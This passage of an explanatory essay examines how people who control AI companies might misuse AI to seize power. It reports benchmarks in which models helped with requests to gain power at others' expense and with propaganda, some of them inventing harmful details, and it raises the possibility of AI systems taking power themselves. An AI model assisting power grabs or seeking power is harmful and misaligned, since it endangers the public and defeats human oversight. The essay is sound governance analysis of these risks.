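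Training of this kind has had partial and uneven results. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help gaining power at someone else's expense. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests when an individual would lose power and 41% when a whole society would. Across all the requests in the main test, including milder ones, individual models' refusal rates ranged from about 1% to about 35%.

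Helping someone gain power is not always wrong, even when someone else loses it, as when a promotion displaces a manager. The requests did not specify a method, so a model could suggest a lawful one. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have changed some answers. But the models helped with more than half of the requests in which a society would lose power, and they were only somewhat more reluctant to help users who already had a lot of power. When a user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled, which might help if one AI system passed a harmful order to others.

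The results are similar for propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models with claims from real operations by authoritarian states to influence opinion in other countries. Most of the models assisted at least some of the time. Some models invented details that made the claims more harmful, while others complied but toned them down.

All these tests used publicly available models, but the people who control an AI company can retrain its models to stop refusing. A soldier who refuses to fire on protesters may face a court martial, but the general can't retrain the soldier overnight to obey. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a political constitution limits the ruler's power in order to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's "constitution" does not set out to do.

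People who refuse can also warn others, but a model might only decline. Anthropic's absolute rules restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to stop other people from doing the same things. Anthropic also asks Claude to be cautious about acting on its own when it finds evidence of wrongdoing, because it may lack context and can't always check what it has seen. This caution reasonably guards against false accusations, but it means a plotter whose AI refused might be able to try another system without anyone finding out.

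Would-be plotters have a different reason to hesitate, because they would have to trust the AI. One contributor to the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who used AI systems to seize power couldn't easily use people to control those systems at the same time, so the systems might take power for themselves. This risk might deter a careful person, but an overconfident one would be more likely to go ahead.

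### The chance that one of six controllers is high in psychopathy

The fourth premise is partly a matter of numbers. Imagine that six people control the most capable AI, and that each is a random draw from a group in which some fraction of people are high in psychopathy. The chance that at least one of the six is high in it is 1 − (1 − rate)⁶:

| Rate in the group | Chance that at least one of six is high |
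|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 4% | 22% |
| 12% | 54% |

The calculation shows how quickly a small risk grows when several people each have great power. The six people in it are hypothetical, and it is not evidence about the actual heads of AI companies.

The three rates are close to the pooled estimates for adults assessed with the PCL-R, adults assessed with any instrument and people in organisations. None of them comes from founders of giant companies or senior officials. The answer depends largely on which rate is used. With the 0.2% rate that Babiak's team used for the American public, the chance would be only about 1%.

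*What is malevolence?* gives reasons to expect dark traits to be more common among people who control AI than among the public, mainly that people with these traits tend to want power and the traits may help them gain and keep it. In one survey that supports this, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of D, the common core of dark traits. However, Danish politicians scored higher than voters on Honesty-Humility, which suggests the opposite. Both results come from self-reports, and neither survey covered business leaders.

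It is also doubtful that the leaders' traits are independent. People who run AI companies have often worked together, chosen each other as co-founders or raised money from the same investors. If those investors or colleagues favoured callous people, they would influence the selection of several leaders. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that selection favours callousness so strongly that 20% of leaders are high in psychopathy, and that otherwise none are. The average rate is still 4%, but the chance that at least one of six leaders is high in psychopathy falls from 22% to 15%, while the chance that two or more are rises from 2% to 7%.

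The relevant figure also depends on how many controllers it takes to do great harm. It is 22% if any one of the six could do it alone, but only the 4% base rate if just one of them ever gains a decisive lead and dark traits don't affect which one does.

### Whether unchecked power matters more than character

If unchecked power corrupts most people, it matters less who holds it. The die-roll experiments offer some support for this. When people reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they gave a machine exact rules for reporting, and about half were when they trained it by choosing examples of honest or dishonest reports. When they only set a goal, somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 12 to 16% were honest.

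No plausible rate of psychopathy could explain a rise in dishonesty from 5% to more than 84%. Most of the cheaters were presumably ordinary people who found cheating easier when a machine did it for them. The stakes were small and there was no visible victim, so the results may not apply to someone deciding whether to ignore an election. But a leader who tells an AI system to "win the contract" is also setting a goal and letting a machine choose the methods.

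Most people who could seize power might never try, and those who did would be unusual. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* says that people vary greatly in kindness, and that those willing to take over are more likely to have dark triad traits.

How much a leader's character matters depends on how much more likely people high in psychopathy are than others to abuse unchecked power. Suppose they make up 4% of the people who control AI. If they are ten times as likely as the others to abuse that power, they will account for about 29% of the abuses, and even a perfect test for psychopathy would leave most abuses unprevented. If they are 100 times as likely, they will account for about 81%, and a good test could prevent most of them. Nobody has measured this ratio, and *What is malevolence?* lists the effect of power on malevolent behaviour as an open question.

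### Proposals to test leaders' personalities

On the day Altman returned to OpenAI, Michael Watkins, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, called for something like a character test for people who make decisions about AI. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), he compares advanced AI to a weapon of mass destruction. The US military screens the people who handle nuclear weapons, and Watkins thinks people with dark personalities should similarly be kept from making decisions about AI. He wants "lighter and wiser personalities" to oversee AI companies' decisions, and he wants leaders who make "dark decisions" to lose the right to work at AI firms.

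Watkins is right that an ordinary company's failures mostly hurt its own investors and staff, while mistakes with AI could hurt everyone. But Watkins does not explain who would choose the wiser people or judge whether a decision was dark. Watkins also questions a named chief executive's fitness based on a magazine quotation about his preparations for disasters, which is weak evidence even by the standards of assessing people from a distance.

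The article includes an illustrative test, which Watkins says is not a real instrument. People rate themselves on 40 statements, so a manipulative person could fake the answers. Only some of the statements concern dark traits, while others cover panic attacks, low mood and social anxiety, which are not signs of callousness. One warning sign is "I worry a lot about making mistakes", although many people would want the head of an AI company to worry about mistakes.

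Nuclear screening also differs from screening founders because it covers people who guard, maintain or operate the weapons, and their superiors can take them off the job. The US president, who can order the weapons used, does not have to pass it. A founder with most of a company's votes is closer to the president's position, since nobody has the authority to require a test or act on the result.

Even an honest test with good accuracy would make many mistakes. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidates are high in psychopathy, and that a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others:

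| | High in psychopathy | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 people flagged, or about 30%, are actually high in psychopathy. The test would still be useful to a company with plenty of candidates, because only about 1.2% of those it cleared would be high in psychopathy, compared with 5% of all candidates. The company would wrongly reject 95 candidates, but it could hire others. The test would be weaker grounds for removing a sitting leader, because a flagged leader would probably not be high in psychopathy. If none of six AI leaders were high in psychopathy, the test would still have a 47% chance of flagging at least one.

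Faking, which no existing test can rule out, makes the results worse. If half of the 50 true cases could always fake a pass, the test would catch only 20 of the 50. The share of true cases among those flagged would fall to about 17%, and about 3.4% of those cleared would be high in psychopathy. The people who got through would probably be the better manipulators, and they would now have a passing result to show as evidence of good character.

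*What is malevolence?* warns that people with dark traits can hold sincere moral beliefs, so a leader's genuine wish to make AI safe or to cure diseases would not rule those traits out.

### Former colleagues and protected dissent

Colleagues' ratings in Babiak's companies suggest that leaders find it harder to fool people who have worked under them than to fake answers on a questionnaire. *What is malevolence?* recommends better background checks for high-stakes jobs, and more thorough ones as the stakes rise. Former subordinates would be the most useful people to ask, especially those who no longer depend on the leader for money or references.

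The leader should not choose the raters the way some participants in Anderson's research did. An outside investigator could take a random sample of everyone who had reported to the leader in the past ten years and ask each of them about specific events. Answers to questions such as "Did this person ever punish someone for bringing bad news?" are easier to check than answers about empathy. One hostile account may only reflect a grudge, but similar accounts from people who have never discussed the matter are much stronger evidence.

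A leader may get worse with power after a one-time background check, so the essay also proposes places where staff can report concerns, prizes for whistleblowers, and money for their legal costs, with safeguards against false reports. These would help with overconfident leaders too, because an engineer can report that a system failed a safety test without judging the chief executive's character.

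But reports have to reach someone with the power to act. Babiak's companies overlooked the bad ratings they had on file, and OpenAI's directors heard serious complaints in 2023 but could not make their decision last. AI may also reduce the number of witnesses, because a company that replaces nine-tenths of its staff with AI systems will have far fewer people who could notice wrongdoing.

### Dividing control

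Dividing control over AI can remove the need to judge a leader's character correctly. A company could require three people, at least two of them appointed by outsiders, to approve any change to what its strongest model will refuse to do. It could also keep records of these changes that no executive can delete, and let auditors test the model for secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours counts such audits and better internal security among the more practical measures.

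If each of the three approvers independently had a 4% chance of being high in psychopathy, the chance that all three were would be less than one in 15,000. That figure greatly understates the risk if the leader picks the other two, or if all three would become very rich from the same decision. Whether the approvers are independent matters more than how many there are. An approver who is free to say no can also stop a kind but overconfident leader.

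Divided control has drawbacks. Three people may fail to agree in an emergency, and one of them may block a good decision out of caution or spite. Companies may also fear that a rival without such rules will overtake them. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority may be able to abolish the rules once the rules become inconvenient. If a founder can repeal a rule alone, it restrains him or her only as long as he or she agrees with it, so the power to change the rules has to be divided as well.
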